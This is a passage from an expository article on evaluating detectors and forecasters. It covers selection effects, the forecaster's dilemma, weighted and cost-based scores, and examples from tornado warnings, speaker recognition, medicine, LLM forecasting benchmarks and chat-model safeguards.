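The keyword search uses only the transcript, not the label, so the evaluator can apply it before anyone knows the answers. It raises the base rate from 5% to 24%. Flagging nothing still scores 76% on the subset, so the evaluator has to recompute the trivial scores.

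The subset also shows a weakness that Youden's J hid. The detector's J falls from 0.70 on the whole set to 0.37 on the subset, because the detector wrongly flags 70 of the 152 clean conversations about restricted topics. Although J does not depend on the ratio of violations to clean transcripts, it rises with the share of clean transcripts that are easy to classify.

Tornado warnings are an extreme case, because the number of easy negatives has no natural limit. The US National Weather Service can count its warnings, the tornadoes it warned of and the ones it missed, but not its correct rejections, because issuing no warning amounts to forecasting "no tornado" for every place at every moment. Between 1986 and 2003, the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 30% to more than 75%, and the critical success index, which ignores correct rejections, rose from about 0.13 to 0.23. The later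 figures imply that for every 100 tornadoes, forecasters warned of about 75, missed 25 and raised about 225 false alarms.

An evaluator can fill in the missing cell by leaving out the trivially easy cases and assuming that a tornado occurs in, say, 10% of the difficult ones. The results depend heavily on the assumed percentage.

| Assumed share of difficult cases with a tornado | Cases without one, per 100 tornadoes | False-alarm rate | J | Accuracy | Accuracy of never warning |
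|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 0.75 | 0 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 10% | 900 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 75% | 90% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 97.5% | 99% |

The warnings and the tornadoes are the same in every row, so an assumed share can't replace a rule for deciding which cases count as difficult. One such rule counts a forecast every ten minutes whenever radar shows storm tops above 40,000 feet. Anyone can apply it without knowing whether a tornado followed. But the ten-minute interval is arbitrary, and a five-minute interval would double the number of cases.

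The rule also has to stay the same for everything the evaluator compares. Suppose forecasters raise 300 false alarms in 900 difficult cases without a tornado. Better radar then makes 300 of those cases trivially easy, and the evaluator stops counting them. If the forecasters now raise 250 false alarms in the remaining 600 cases, their false-alarm rate has risen from 33% to 42%, even though they raise fewer false alarms. The same thing happens if each developer of a misuse detector removes the transcripts that its own filter marks as harmless, because the developer with the best filter then faces the hardest test.

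Selection affects even the critical success index. Officials have more reason to look for tornado damage where they expected a tornado, so one that strikes empty country without a warning may never be recorded. Leaving out these misses raises both recall and the index.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the 50 violations measures recall, which is perfect for a strategy that flags everything. Adding 50 clean transcripts lowers that strategy's score to 50% accuracy. If the evaluator matches the clean transcripts closely to the violations, as in the balanced pairs used in visual question answering, surface cues also lose much of their value. The transcripts are still selected by label, but both labels are included, whereas recall and specificity are each calculated from only one.

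Selection by outcome is harder to spot when the forecasts are numbers. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1. A third of the variance comes from a predictable part, and the rest is noise. The perfect forecaster states the predictable part, and the "extremist" states that number plus 2.5.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
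|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The largest outcomes are mostly those where the noise was positive, which no forecaster could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only 2/3, so the perfect forecast is on average 1.33 too low. The extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high. This effect is stronger when the outcome is less predictable. When the predictable part explains nearly all of the outcome, the perfect forecast scores better on the extremes too.

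The same reversal occurs with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that forecast US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over the whole period, a model whose parameters change over time did best. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation, it did worse than simpler models with fixed parameters. On the high-inflation quarters, all four models also seemed to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is implausible.

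The public usually judges forecasters after disasters, which creates a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. If forecasters expect scrutiny only after a catastrophe, their safest policy is to predict one every time. For example, after an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. They were acquitted in 2015.

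Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes the same problem in supermarket sales forecasts. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, because nobody forecasts negative sales. Grouping items by actual sales therefore makes even a perfect forecast look too high for slow sellers, and typically too low for fast ones. Tichy recommends grouping by forecast instead. Items forecast to sell ten should then sell ten on average. Because the forecast is known in advance, grouping by it gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate.

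### Weighted scoring rules

A less drastic approach is to keep every item but give more weight to the important outcomes. This encourages exaggeration too. Take the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the evaluator multiplies the penalty by w₁ when the event happens and by w₀ when it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is g then expects a penalty of

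g w₁ (1 − p)² + (1 − g) w₀ p²

for stating p. This is smallest at

p = w₁g / [w₁g + w₀(1 − g)],

which equals g only if the weights are equal. With w₀ = 0, the best forecast is 100% every time, as in scoring only the violations.

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues used such a score in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024). They gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, 78 questions from a prediction market among Google employees, where people trade on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a probability. The model's Brier score was 0.122, better than the market's 0.133. Most of the events did not happen, and the model tended to give low probabilities, so Pratt and colleagues averaged the score for events that happened with the score for those that did not. On this measure the market did better, scoring 0.175 to the model's 0.196.

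The scores imply that about a quarter of the events happened. At that share, under the weighting, a forecaster who believes an event is 10% likely scores best by saying 25%, and one who believes 50% scores best by saying 75%. The market's probabilities were higher on average than the model's (33% against 25%), so part of the market's win may come from the weighting. But low probabilities alone cannot explain the model's original result, because saying 25% for every question would score about 0.19.

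Their other test is more convincing. They reworded every question to ask whether the event would *not* happen. A consistent forecaster's probabilities for the two versions would add up to 100%, but the model's average probabilities added up to only 86%, and its Brier score on the reworded questions was 0.181. Averaged over both wordings, the model scores 0.152 and the market still scores 0.133. Asking each question both ways makes "yes" and "no" equally common, so no constant forecast can score better than 0.25, and a forecaster's best strategy is still to report the probabilities it believes.

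For quantities such as rainfall or losses, an evaluator can emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration by attaching the weight to thresholds instead of outcomes. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

∫ w(z) [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The formula calculates the forecast's Brier score at every threshold z and adds up these scores with weights w(z). Setting w(z) to 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it restricts the score to what the forecaster said about extremes. The score still includes days without an extreme, so false alarms count. In the simulation, with the threshold at the top 5%, the perfect forecast scores 0.018, the long-run average 0.019 and the extremist 0.575.

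The gap between 0.018 and 0.019 suggests a limitation of weighted scores. Lerch and colleagues found that they were often no better than ordinary scores at distinguishing a good forecast from a slightly worse one. Weighted scores can also reward the opposite mistake, underestimating the chance of extremes. If no outcome in the test exceeds the threshold, the forecaster who gave extremes the lowest probability gets the best score, and one who called them impossible gets a perfect score. An event with a 1% chance on each occasion has about a 60% chance of never occurring in a test of 50 independent occasions.

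### Choosing by a baseline's failures

An evaluator can also keep only the items that a baseline gets wrong, which means the baseline scores zero on them. With two labels, a system that always gives the opposite of the baseline's answer scores 100% on these items, however bad it is on the full test. Flagging nothing scores 90% on the 105 transcripts that the detector gets wrong, because 95 of them are false alarms. With four labels, reversing the baseline's answer no longer identifies the correct one, but guessing at random among the other three scores 33% on average, compared with 25% for guessing among all four.

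This selection also treats competing systems unequally. Suppose two systems and the baseline are each 90% accurate. One system's mistakes are unrelated to the baseline's, so it scores 90% on the baseline's failures. The other shares half of the baseline's mistakes, so it scores 50%.

Builders of language benchmarks have used a method of this kind, called adversarial filtering, to remove questions that a model could answer from superficial patterns. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) objects that filtering can also remove questions that test skills the task requires but the filtering model already has. The harder test may then no longer represent the task.

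*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) measured the effect on rankings. On two datasets where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, every model scored between 35% and 45% after the strongest filtering, so a few answers could change the order. When the filtering model and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model's rank never improved.

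Keeping only the items that a baseline fails also concentrates wrong labels. If 20 of 1,000 items have the wrong label and a baseline gives the true answer to 95% of all items, it is marked wrong on about 49 correctly labelled items and 19 mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 2% to 28%, and a perfect system would score only 72% on the subset.

An evaluator can use a baseline's mistakes to adjust scores without deleting any questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which gives less credit for success on easy questions and smaller penalties for failure on hard ones. For questions from prediction markets, the difficulty is the market's squared error. If a question resolves "yes", the difficulty is 0.01 if the market was at 90% and 0.64 if it was at 20%. Subtracting the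 difficulty from a forecaster's squared error gives a score of exactly zero to anyone who copies the market. The forecaster cannot change the amount subtracted, so reporting honest probabilities is still the best strategy, and a forecaster who contradicts a well-calibrated market loses points instead of earning 100%.

### Forecasting questions where nothing usually changes

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and the answer is "no" if nothing changes. A forecaster can also use the current market price as the default without knowing anything about the subject. Recent tests of language models include one or both of these defaults as baselines.

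In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models the text of 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no prices. On the later half of the questions, always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" scores 0.216. Four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, worse than this constant forecast. The best model's score improves on that of a constant 50% forecast by 27%, but on that of the base rate by only 15%.

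The later half consists of questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, supposedly after every Claude model's training cutoff. But Li and colleagues list a cutoff of January 2026 for one of these models, so its training data may include some of the answers.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) selected questions by a condition known in advance. They dropped markets priced below 10% or above 90%, which removes most questions with an obvious answer. They recorded search results every two days while the questions were open and gave the same results to four models released before the batch began. The batch has 144 scored questions.

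| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 |
| Four models, question only | 0.258 to 0.300 |
| Market price at the start | 0.215 |
| Four models, with search results up to the last collection | 0.217 to 0.244 |
| Market price at the last collection | 0.176 |

Without search results, none of the models beat a constant 50%. The Claude models in the Polymarket test had beaten a stricter constant with the same kind of input. The models and questions differ, but much of the earlier advantage most likely came from questions with obvious answers, which ForecastGym leaves out. Even with search results, the models did no better than copying the opening price.

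The market's opening prices decided which questions stayed in the test, which can put the market at a disadvantage when it is scored on them. Suppose two forecasters each know the answers to half the questions, independently of each other, and say 50% for the rest. Both score 0.125 overall, but on the questions where the first is unsure, the first scores a worse 0.25 while the second still scores 0.125. The market still beat every model, so the selection did not create its lead. Tao and colleagues also split the questions by type. On match winners and other standard sports bets, which make up more than half the test, the models came within 0.004 of the market. Nearly all of the gap came from the other questions.

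Forecasters who can see the market price need to be scored against it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a system that finds the price can match the crowd just by copying it, and proposes measuring its edge over the crowd.

Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a baseline of this kind for 400 questions from ForecastBench, which combines prediction-market questions with questions about data series, such as whether a share price will rise. The baseline uses no language model. It copies the market price where there is one and otherwise predicts the share of similar questions that resolved "yes". Of four forecasting systems, all of which received the market prices, only Murphy's was significantly better than the baseline overall. Its clear gains came from the data-series questions, and on market questions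 its lead over the price was within the margin of error.

Murphy ran this test on past questions with date-limited web search, and an audit found information from after the date limit in 1.5% of the search results. Such leaks can improve scores a great deal. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the questions had closed, using only date filters, one model's Brier score improved to 0.080 with one search service.

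ForecastBench has also led to a dispute over human performance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people who have an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. It cautions that the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replies in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters lead models on market questions in another of the benchmark's leaderboards, by 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The company has an interest in the result, but reporting the two question types separately is sound because a question's type is known in advance. New forecasts from people and models on the same questions would be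 better evidence than either leaderboard.

### The price in precision

A smaller test gives a noisier score. The standard error of an accuracy a on n independent items is √[a(1 − a)/n]. At 80% accuracy, it is 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 items and 5.7 points on 50. The error is even larger if those 50 items come from only a few distinct cases.

The other 950 items would not necessarily have helped to compare two systems. Suppose both systems get all 950 right. On the remaining 50, system A alone is right on 15, system B alone is right on 5, and they agree on the other 30. A leads by 20 percentage points on the subset and by one point on the full set. A test that uses only the items where they disagree gives a p-value of 0.04 in both cases. Leaving out items that both systems get right makes the difference easier to see, but no more or less certain. The subset loses information when it leaves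 out items on which the systems differ.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a good forecasting system can improve on a well-calibrated market's Brier score by only about 0.01 to 0.03. If the system's probabilities are correct and differ from the market's by d, its expected gain is d² per question, with a standard deviation of at most d. An 80% chance of detecting that gain at the 5% significance level then requires up to about 7.8/d² independent questions, which is 780 for a gain of 0.01 and 260 for a gain of 0.03. ForecastGym's first batch has 144.

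### From the subset back to real traffic

A score on an informative subset does not predict performance in use, because the subset has a different mix of items. If the evaluator kept all violations and a random sample of clean transcripts, recall and specificity carry over, and precision follows from the real base rate. Probabilities need a correction too. The odds of a violation have to be multiplied by

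[π / (1 − π)] / [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)],

where π is the base rate in use and πₛ the base rate in the subset. A probability of 90% on a balanced subset means odds of 9 to 1. At a real base rate of 5%, these shrink by a factor of 19, which leaves a probability of 32%.

If the clean transcripts were chosen because they are hard, or by a condition such as the keyword search, the evaluator also needs results for the items left out. The evaluator can then combine the error counts for the two groups in the proportions expected in use. The detector wrongly flagged 70 of the 152 clean transcripts that the search found and 25 of the 798 that it did not find. Suppose the search picks out only 5% of real conversations instead of 20%, and everything else within the two groups stays the same.

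| Per 1,000 conversations | Test set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 10 |
| False alarms, found by the search | 70 | 17.5 |
| False alarms, not found by the search | 25 | 29.7 |
| Precision | 0.36 on the subset, 0.30 overall | 0.17 |
| Recall | 0.83 on the subset, 0.80 overall | 0.70 |

Most of the false alarms in real traffic come from conversations that the subset left out as easy. The detector is right on 97% of the clean ones among them, but there are so many that its false alarms on the other 3% outnumber its hits three to one. An evaluator can estimate the false-alarm rate by labeling a random sample of the items left out. If the sample contains 100 of the 800, each sampled item represents eight, so three false alarms in the sample suggest about 24 in all 800.

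## Reporting misses and false alarms by their cost

On real traffic, the detector in the last example raises about 47 false alarms for every 10 hits. That may be a good trade if a false alarm costs a reviewer half a minute, and a bad one if it suspends an innocent user's account. An evaluator can make this judgement explicit by giving each kind of error a cost:

expected cost per item = C_miss × π × miss rate + C_fa × (1 − π) × false-alarm rate.

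C_miss is the cost of one miss, C_fa is the cost of one false alarm, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall. Never flagging anything costs C_miss × π per item, and flagging everything costs C_fa × (1 − π). The normalised cost is the system's expected cost divided by the lower of these two. A perfect system scores 0. A system that scores 1 or more has no practical value, because always giving the same answer would cost no more.

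The cost of a miss or a false alarm is how much more it costs than the correct decision would have. If reviewing any flagged transcript costs 1 and an undetected violation costs 51, a miss costs 50, because flagging the violation would still have cost 1.

Suppose a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1. On the 1,000 transcripts with 50 violations, never flagging costs 2,500 and always flagging costs 950. A system with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 5% misses 10 violations and raises 47.5 false alarms on average, for a total cost of 547.5 and a normalised cost of 547.5/950 = 0.58. If a miss costs only 10, never flagging costs 500 and becomes the constant answer with the lower cost. The system then costs 147.5, for a normalised cost of 147.5/500 = 0.30. The last column of the table is for the detector from the first section, which has the same recall but a false-alarm rate of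 10%.

| Cost of a miss | Never flag | Always flag | System with 5% false alarms | Its normalised cost | Normalised cost with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 950 | 57.5 | 1.15 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 500 | 950 | 147.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 19 | 950 | 950 | 237.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 950 | 547.5 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 950 | 1,047.5 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

Subtracting the normalised cost from 1 gives skill. In the first row, where both errors cost the same, the detector's skill is 1 − 2.10 = −1.1, the same as the figure calculated from accuracy. In the third row it is 0.70, which is Youden's J.

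Both systems also look best in the third row. As long as never flagging is the constant answer with the lower cost, the normalised cost falls as the cost of a miss rises, because the constant answer's cost grows faster than the system's. Once always flagging costs less, the constant answer's cost stops growing and the normalised cost rises again. The normalised cost is lowest at a cost ratio of (1 − π)/π, where it equals the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate. Balanced accuracy weights these two rates equally, so it scores any fixed set of flags at the cost ratio most favourable to those flags.

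A system beats both constant answers if

false alarms / hits < C_miss / C_fa < correct rejections / misses.

For the detector, this range runs from 95/40 = 2.4 to 855/10 = 85.5. For Finley's tornado forecasts, it runs from 2.6 to 117. Accuracy corresponds to a ratio of 1, which is outside both ranges. The 500 additional warnings imagined earlier would have added 485 false alarms and 15 hits, so they would have been worthwhile if a missed tornado cost more than 32 times as much as a false alarm.

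People who report accuracy have therefore chosen a cost ratio, even if they never mention one. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) had a language model review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, with a share above 50%. At the third, a health conference, ROC AUC was more common.

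The cost ratio also determines when a system should flag a transcript. If the system's estimated probability of a violation is p, flagging has the lower expected cost when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_fa. The best threshold is therefore C_fa/(C_fa + C_miss), which is about 2% when a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm and 9% when it costs 10 times as much. A system with accurate probabilities can use a different threshold for each cost ratio, so it can be useful over a much wider range of ratios than a fixed set of flags.

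### Speaker recognition at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has evaluated speaker recognition systems since 1996. In each trial, a system compares a recording with samples of a target person's voice and decides whether that person is speaking. According to *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), the main criterion from 1997 to 2010 was the detection cost function, a weighted sum of the miss and false-alarm rates. It remains the basis of the score.

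In the plan for the 2024 round, NIST (2024) sets both error costs to 1 and assumes that the target person is speaking in 1% of trials. It then divides the expected cost by the cheaper of always accepting and always rejecting. With these settings, always rejecting is cheaper, and the formula simplifies to

normalised cost = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate, where β = (C_fa/C_miss) × (1 − π)/π = 99.

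NIST repeats the calculation with a base rate of 0.5%, where β is 199, and averages the two results. If a system missed 10% of targets and accepted 0.1% of other speakers at both settings, its costs would be 0.199 and 0.299, for an average of 0.249. If it instead accepted 1% of other speakers, its average cost would be 1.59. A system that rejected everyone without analyzing the audio would have an average cost of 1.

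NIST sets the threshold for every system. Each system submits a log-likelihood ratio for each trial, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the target person, and NIST accepts every trial where this ratio exceeds log β. At a base rate of 1%, the evidence has to favour the target by more than 99 to 1 to outweigh the prior odds against. A system that ranks trials well can therefore still have a cost above 1 if its ratios overstate the evidence.

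NIST also reports a minimum cost, using the threshold that works best on the test data. This can't exceed 1, because a high enough threshold rejects everyone. The gap between the actual and minimum costs comes largely from setting the threshold badly. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a speaker-verification challenge in 2026, includes only the minimum as its cost measure. That is adequate for comparing how well systems separate speakers, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have chosen the right threshold without knowing the test set's correct answers.

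The evaluator chooses the base rate in the formula, and as *The BOSARIS Toolkit* notes, it need not match the share of target trials in the test set. NIST can therefore include plenty of target trials to measure the miss rate precisely and still score systems as if targets were rare. For telephone speech in 2018, NIST used base rates of 1% and 0.5%. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2022) used 1% and 5%, and the 2024 round returned to 1% and 0.5%. The system with a 10% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would have had a cost of 0.159 under the 2021 settings and 0.249 under those of 2024, so a comparison between years has to start from the error rates.

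*t-DCF* (2018) points out that the two costs and the base rate can be combined into a single number, the effective prior, without changing how systems rank. It is

C_miss × π / [C_miss × π + C_fa × (1 − π)].

For the transcripts with a miss cost of 50, this is 2,500/3,450, or 72%. Flagging everything becomes the better constant answer because these costs have the same effect as equal costs on a test with 72% violations. Uncertainty about the base rate is therefore the same problem as uncertainty about the costs, and an evaluator can deal with both by varying one number.

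### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers make the same comparison with treating everyone and treating no one. Vickers and Elkin introduced their version in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts from the threshold probability t, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose treatment, and defines

net benefit = hits/n − (false alarms/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients. The threshold takes the place of the cost ratio. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019), a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This means a threshold of 10%, and nine unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer.

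The guide's example is a hypothetical group of men, 10% of whom have a dangerous cancer, and a test with a recall of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.90. Applying the formula at three thresholds gives

| Threshold | Unnecessary biopsies that equal one missed cancer | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

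At the 10% threshold, the test has the same net benefit as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. At 5%, the test still has a positive net benefit, but biopsying everyone has a higher one because the test misses 60% of the cancers. A positive net benefit is therefore not enough to justify using a test.

Flores and colleagues prove that net benefit and expected cost give the same information at a given threshold. The expected cost per patient, in units of one miss, is the base rate minus the net benefit. Net benefit can be misleading when comparing two groups of patients, because its maximum is each group's base rate. *Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief*, a study of patients with organophosphate poisoning, reports these figures at a threshold of 20%. The last two columns are calculated from them.

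| Patients | Model | Treat everyone | Treat no one | Base rate | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96, used to build the model | 0.461 | 0.414 | 0 | 53% | 0.60 |
| 42, used to check it | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0 | 31% | 0.55 |

The model's net benefit fell by more than half on the second group, yet it did slightly better there relative to the best constant answer. Most of the fall reflects the lower base rate. Comparing the model with treating no one also makes it look far more useful than it is, because treating everyone would have achieved 0.414 of the 0.461 net benefit. The model's normalised cost on the second group is very uncertain because that group had only 42 patients.

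The model in *Machine Learning Stratification of Periodontal and Cerebrovascular Disease Status* mostly beats treating everyone, but at several thresholds it gains little over treating no one. The paper says that this does not establish clinical utility.

Decision curves are now common in medical research. A PubMed search for the term found more than 3,400 results for 2022, according to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*.

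Like NIST's actual cost, net benefit penalises a model for inaccurate probabilities. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predicted risks by ten. Every patient keeps the same rank, so ROC AUC doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told his risk was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy.

### Why one error rate is not enough

A classifier that always gives the same answer can pass any test that measures only one kind of error. A trained model can give the same answer almost every time without anyone noticing, as in Bayizere's audit of a system for sorting patients' messages.

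The audit originally required only a recall of at least 0.95 on critical messages, because missing a critical case seemed the most serious failure. One model passed with a recall of 0.9749 by labelling 7,633 of the 7,793 urgent messages as critical, and its recall on urgent messages was 0.0083. Its precision on critical messages was 0.5337, slightly below the 0.5349 (8,962/16,755) that would result from labelling every message in both classes as critical.

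The gate also rejected a model that still distinguished all three classes, because its recall on critical messages was too low. A separate check for degenerate models, which looked for high recall with precision below 0.5, missed the model that the gate had approved. According to Bayizere, the precision limit should have been computed from the test set, because the precision that merging achieves depends on the mix of classes.

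We can also use the published figures to compare results by how serious the errors are. In the table, a miss is a critical message labelled as something else, and a false alarm is any other message labelled critical.

| | Approved model | Merge critical and urgent | Call everything critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 225 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 7,633 | 7,793 | 8,980 |
| Cost if a miss costs 10 | 9,883 | 7,793 | 8,980 |
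| Normalised cost | 1.10 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

If a missed critical case is more than about six times as harmful as a false alarm, calling every message critical would do less harm than using the model. At lower ratios, the model can do better than giving every message the same label, but merging the two classes would do less harm still unless a miss is less harmful than a false alarm.

Bayizere replaced the gate with three conditions that a model has to meet together:

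- Recall on critical messages must be at least 0.95.
- Macro F1 must exceed 2/3. If a model never gets one of three classes right, that class has an F1 of 0, so the average of the three cannot be higher than 2/3.
- Precision on critical messages must exceed the precision of merging by 0.10. On this test set, that means a precision of at least 0.635.

This gate would have rejected the approved model, but it still permits a model that nearly ignores a class, because one class can have an F1 as low as 0.016 when the macro F1 is 0.672. The numbers are also partly arbitrary, since Bayizere could not trace a source for the 0.95 and calls the margin of 0.10 a placeholder for a clinical judgement that nobody has made. All the rates come from nine distinct sentences, so they show a fault in the gate but are weak evidence of how either model would perform in a clinic.

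If each kind of error had needed a cost, someone would have had to make that clinical judgement before approving a model. With three classes there are six kinds of error, and each needs its own cost. For instance, labelling an urgent message as routine could delay care, while labelling it as critical takes up attention that another patient may need.

### Very rare events

When the events to be detected are rare, a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million events, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so its precision is 90/10,089, or 0.9%. To reach a precision of 50% with the same recall, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless events.

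Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small computer installation with a million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so the base rate is 0.002%.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 in 100,000 | 67% |
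| 0.70 | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 1.00 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Reducing recall by nearly a third hardly changes precision, but a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 makes almost every alarm false. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a detector can be.

An ordinary test set is too small to show that a detector meets such a requirement. If the detector raises no false alarms on n independent clean items, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean items with no false alarms. A test with 1,000 clean items and no false alarms is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, at which more than 99% of the alarms in Axelsson's example would be false.

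A detector with low precision can still be useful. The detector with a precision of 0.9% beats never flagging if a missed attack costs more than about 111 times as much as a false alarm (9,999/90). It is worth using, for example, if checking an alarm takes a minute and repairing the damage from a missed attack takes a week.

This calculation assumes that someone checks every alarm. Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate about one false alarm for every real one, and thought even this was generous. He had no experiments from computer security and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, many of whom stop trusting a device when about half its alarms are false. If an operator ignores real alarms, the attacks are missed even though the detector caught them. If the staff can check only 1,000 of the 10,089 alarms and pick them at random, they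 find about nine of the 100 attacks instead of 90. When the number of flags has a fixed limit, Flores and colleagues recommend a different kind of metric, such as precision among the top K items, because the decision about one item then affects the others.

The same arithmetic applies to chat models' safeguards, which are supposed to refuse harmful requests. A harmful request that gets through is a miss, and refusing a harmless request is a false alarm.

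Even when an evaluator reports both error rates, which safeguard is better may depend on the base rate of harmful requests. For example, a strict safeguard might pass 5% of harmful requests and refuse 2% of harmless ones, while a lenient one might pass 15% and refuse 0.2%.

| | Strict: harmful passed | Strict: harmless refused | Lenient: harmful passed | Lenient: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
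| Benchmark, 500 harmful and 500 harmless | 25 | 10 | 75 | 1 |
| Traffic, 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless | 50 | 19,980 | 150 | 1,998 |

On the benchmark, the strict safeguard stops 50 more harmful requests but refuses nine more harmless ones. In traffic, it stops 100 more harmful requests but refuses 17,982 more harmless ones. It is the better choice there only if letting one harmful request through is worse than refusing about 180 harmless ones. That may well be true for weapon-making instructions but not for rude jokes, so giving all harmful requests the same weight would hide this difference.

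### Disputed and convenient costs

People may disagree about the costs of misses and false alarms, but evidence can sometimes narrow the disagreement. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the side effect is as bad as a heart attack, the drug is worthwhile only for patients with a risk above 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug lowered the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. People can still disagree about how the side effect compares with a heart attack, but that is a specific medical question.

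If people still disagree about the cost ratio, an evaluator can report the normalised cost over a range of ratios. Suppose a more cautious detector finds only 25 of the 50 violations in the transcripts but has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Cost of a miss | Cautious detector | Original detector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 19 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 1.33 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.64 | 1.15 |

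The cautious detector is better if a miss is less than 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and the original detector is better if the ratio is higher. Someone who thinks a miss is 10 times as bad and someone who thinks it is 50 times as bad can therefore agree on the original detector. If a miss is 100 times as bad, flagging everything is better than using either detector.

The table also shows how someone could choose costs to flatter a system. The maker of the cautious detector could report its score at a ratio of 3, where it wins. The maker of either detector could report its score at 19, where both get their best scores. NIST prevents this by publishing the costs and base rates before the evaluation, although participants can then tune their systems to those settings. A curve is harder to manipulate, but someone still chooses where it starts and ends. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and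 colleagues stop at a threshold of 20% and give a reason that readers can judge: they consider it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before a biopsy.

Averaging the curve into a single number brings the problem back. Flores and colleagues point out that the Brier score equals the expected cost averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, if the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to 2 at every threshold. Half the weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm costs more than a miss. Most of these thresholds are irrelevant for a cancer test. Flores and colleagues therefore propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. A miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm at the 5% threshold and 4 times as much at 20%.

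Two evaluators who agree on a range of cost ratios could still rank systems differently if they average over it on different scales. If a miss costs between 10 and 100 times as much as a false alarm, the thresholds run from about 9% down to 1%. Giving each threshold equal weight puts half the weight on ratios between 10 and 19. Giving equal weight to equal multiples of the ratio puts half the weight on ratios between 10 and about 32.

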